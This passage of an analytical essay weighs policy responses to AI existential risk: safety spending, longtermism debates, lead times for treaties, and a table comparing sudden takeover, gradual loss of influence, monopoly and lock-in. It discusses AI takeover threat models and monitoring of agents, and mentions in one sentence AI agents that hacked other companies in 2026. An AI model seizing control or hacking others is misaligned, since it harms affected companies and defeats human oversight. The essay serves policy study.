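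Other models assume far larger effects. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that needs 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that beats the top experts. The company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. These reductions are more than a hundred times as large as Shulman and Thornley's, but Gan describes them as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk.

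*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids the problem by asking what society should pay to remove the danger completely. Even if the risk is about 1%, society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year. This figure is a ceiling because it values complete safety, which nobody can provide. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them.

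### What future generations add

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. Their most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁴, or ten billion lives a century for a million years. Their main estimate is higher, at 10²⁴, because humanity might settle other planets or create conscious digital minds.

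"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. It compares this with spending on bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. The table applies these assumptions to futures of different lengths.

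| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 |
| AI safety, counting only the eight billion people now alive | 0.008 |
| AI safety, counting 1,000 years of future people | 0.1 |
| AI safety, counting a million years of future people | 100 |

AI safety costs $12,500 for each life saved among people alive now. That is more than bednets cost per life, but still very good value for a government that pays up to $10 million to save one. Counting future generations therefore matters more for a donor's choice between charities than for a government's decision whether to fund AI safety at all.

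The figure for a million years assumes that the benefit lasts. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines how quickly it might fade. Suppose people prevent an AI takeover in 2030, but a pandemic kills everyone in 2400. After 2400, the earlier success makes no difference. If an event that ends the benefit has the same chance of happening each year, the average number of years the benefit lasts is one divided by that chance. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety does as much good per dollar as bednets if the benefit lasts 250 years on average, which means an annual chance of 0.4%. If $1 billion achieves only a tenth of what they assume, the benefit has to last 2,500 years on average.

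Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, such as a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Greaves and MacAskill can answer that AI safety still beats bednets by a wide margin on their most cautious estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. That answer works only if their guess about what $1 billion achieves is roughly right.

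The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that pessimism about extinction weakens the longtermist case. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If every century carries a 1% risk, halving this century's risk raises the expected number from 99 to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, which is far from astronomical.

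The main reply is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, halving this century's risk adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. AI might itself cause that fall, for example by helping people prevent wars and pandemics. But that is another long-horizon claim, and the size of the future is not evidence for it. Thorstad also thinks longtermists assume implausibly large future populations. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even a 1% chance of a far larger population can make up most of the average, which brings back Tarsney's worry about small probabilities.

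Hilary Greaves raised a different difficulty in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Saving a child's life affects population, economic growth and politics for generations. There are reasons to think these later effects are good and reasons to think they are bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. AI safety has the same problem because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable, which might bring the danger closer.

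Greaves and MacAskill answer that people who do not know what would help can pay for research to find out, or save the money until they know. The objection succeeds only if society has no useful option now and is almost certain never to find one. This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing can be done, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that anyone could recognise the right answer when they found it.

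Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave longtermism out when deciding how much to spend on reducing existential risk. A government that put preventing the loss of future generations above everything else would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove it. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley believe this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy.

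The philosophical case for longtermism may also support less than people assume. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, points out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of it. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, are unsure whether it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

### Four tests for a plan

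A plan with a large expected benefit can still come too late, or could safely wait, so its lead time has to be compared with the time left. International agreements are especially slow. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If talks on superintelligence began now and went at the same pace, a text would be ready in late 2041, about three years after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

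Such talks might go faster. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible. But the clearest evidence would arrive when little time was left, so diplomats would need to have a draft agreement and a way to check compliance ready by then.

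Reversibility matters for the remedy as well as the harm. A parliament may need only months to repeal a requirement to report large training runs, whereas a country that dismantles its chip factories may need years to rebuild them. People can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the harm is permanent and the remedy is easy to undo.

Some measures are useful whichever forecast is right. Shulman and Thornley give the example of measures against pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. They expect the measures to cost less than that. The measures would also help against an AI-designed pathogen, but officials could justify them without forecasting one.

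Finally, acting too early has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn in their RAND review that premature rules may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, block open-source development and discourage useful research. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people didn't attempt.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) also counts the people who would die while waiting for superintelligence. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom supposes that it would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If it raised average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

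The 97% figure depends on preferring a 3% chance of 1,400 more years to a certain 40, a gamble most people would refuse. Bostrom also considers models in which additional years count for less and safety improves with time. In these models, the best wait is usually less than ten years when the initial risk is substantial, and little or none when it is low. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race towards superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

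By a rough calculation, delaying superintelligence by one year would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, about 0.8% of the world's population, even if superintelligence could prevent every death from the day of its launch. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Research that doesn't cause a delay doesn't have to meet this threshold.

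### Which risks pass

| Risk | Time left compared with lead time | Can people undo the harm? | Measures that also help sooner | Cost of acting too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Possibly too short already | No | Computer security, testing, monitoring of AI agents | Low for testing, high for a long pause |
| Gradual loss of influence | Perhaps decades, but reforms take years | At first | Support for displaced workers, trained human staff | Moderate |
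| Global monopoly | Probably years | While governments are stronger than the company | Competition law, tracking of computing power | Moderate, high for breaking up companies |
| Million-year lock-in | Depends on the event that starts it | No | Anything that prevents a takeover or a coup | High for projects aimed only at distant centuries |

People alive now have more reason to plan for a sudden takeover than for any other AI catastrophe. It could kill them, it would be permanent, and some informed people expect it within a few years. If little time is left, a security upgrade that takes six months may be a better investment than a more effective treaty that takes 15 years. Money spent on testing and monitoring would not be wasted even if no takeover is coming, because they would also catch agents that hack other companies, as some did in 2026.

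Gradual loss of influence is a matter of self-interest too, at least for younger people. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 50 in 2046, and may depend on institutions that no longer need human workers. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so governments can't wait for mass job losses before they start. Keeping enough trained staff to take back important decisions requires similarly early planning. Retaining these staff makes services somewhat more expensive, but a government can reverse the policy if the danger doesn't appear.

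The value of a statistical life is a poor guide to this risk, because people could lose most of their influence without anyone dying. The same is true of a global monopoly. The early signs of a monopoly, such as one company's share of computing power, are relatively easy to track, and governments can still intervene, which favours collecting the data and preparing legal powers now. Breaking up a leading company today would be harder to justify, because it would be difficult to undo and might give the lead to a less careful rival.

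Someone who cares only about people alive now has reason to prevent a takeover or coup that could start a regime lasting until the year 500,000, though no reason to plan for that year itself. The regime might begin within their lifetime, and they would then be among its first subjects. Concern for later generations adds a reason to do more to keep decisions reversible. For example, countries that set up a world government or divided the resources of space could include an expiry date in the agreement. Such a clause would be easy to write and might give the next generation a chance to object, though nobody can show that it would survive for a million years.

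### Acting before or after a warning

In a RAND text drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if transformative AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not. Officials should say which timing assumption such a policy relies on and review it as evidence arrives.

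They also recommend different signals for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before its release. Economic support can respond to actual changes in jobs and wages, if the system for delivering it already exists. Two possible signals for rethinking long timelines are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

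Sarma and colleagues, however, advise against automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what crossing a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But a government that only promises to reassess can keep postponing a decision. One compromise is to require a review whenever AI crosses a threshold, without fixing the policy response in advance.

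A warning is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose it comes one year before the danger and a new inspection agency takes three years to set up. A country that waited for the warning would have no inspectors for the first two years of the danger. If the agency already existed, it might be able to stop a dangerous training run within days. Governments should therefore do the slow parts of a plan in advance and keep the quick, costly parts for when a warning comes. They also need access to the evidence, but AI companies hold most of the information on how far AI has automated their research. Sarma and colleagues therefore want companies to track it in a standard form that they could share.

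### The case for keeping to urgent problems

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It accepts that people must eventually deal with existential risk but says there is "still plenty of time". As evidence, it cites disappointing new models and AI agents that were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician.

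That evidence is out of date, because METR has since found that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. The essay's reasoning can still be sound even if its timetable is wrong. It argues that safety measures become necessary as developers approach general intelligence, so someone who accepts this and sees that progress has accelerated should want those measures sooner. The essay also supports research on today's misaligned systems, and this research meets the test of being useful on several time scales.

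In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema soon after the extinction statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that uncertainty grows so fast the further ahead we look that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. They expected to see a real threat coming, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without them only after someone had automated mining, shipping, construction and chip-making, and people could intervene at each of those steps.

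This is a good argument against expecting robots to replace humanity overnight, and it supports general preparation over detailed plans for one distant scenario. The argument is weaker if people lose control before the checkpoints arrive, because a checkpoint is useful only if the people in charge of it still want to stop the AI and can. In *AI 2027*, the robot factories come only after governments have begun to trust the AI and lost their chance to control it.

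Richards and colleagues also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment, however unlikely, outweighs everything else. The comparison has some force against arguments that depend on 10²⁴ future lives, but little against Shulman and Thornley, who count a finite number of Americans and an ordinary amount of money.

Richards and colleagues note that society spends relatively little on preventing asteroid impacts, and they cite this as an example of sensible priorities. Yet Greaves and MacAskill report that by 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The remaining chance of a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. Governments paid for protection against a very unlikely disaster because it was cheap and astronomers could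 estimate how many asteroids were left to find. AI safety researchers have no comparable way to measure how much danger remains.
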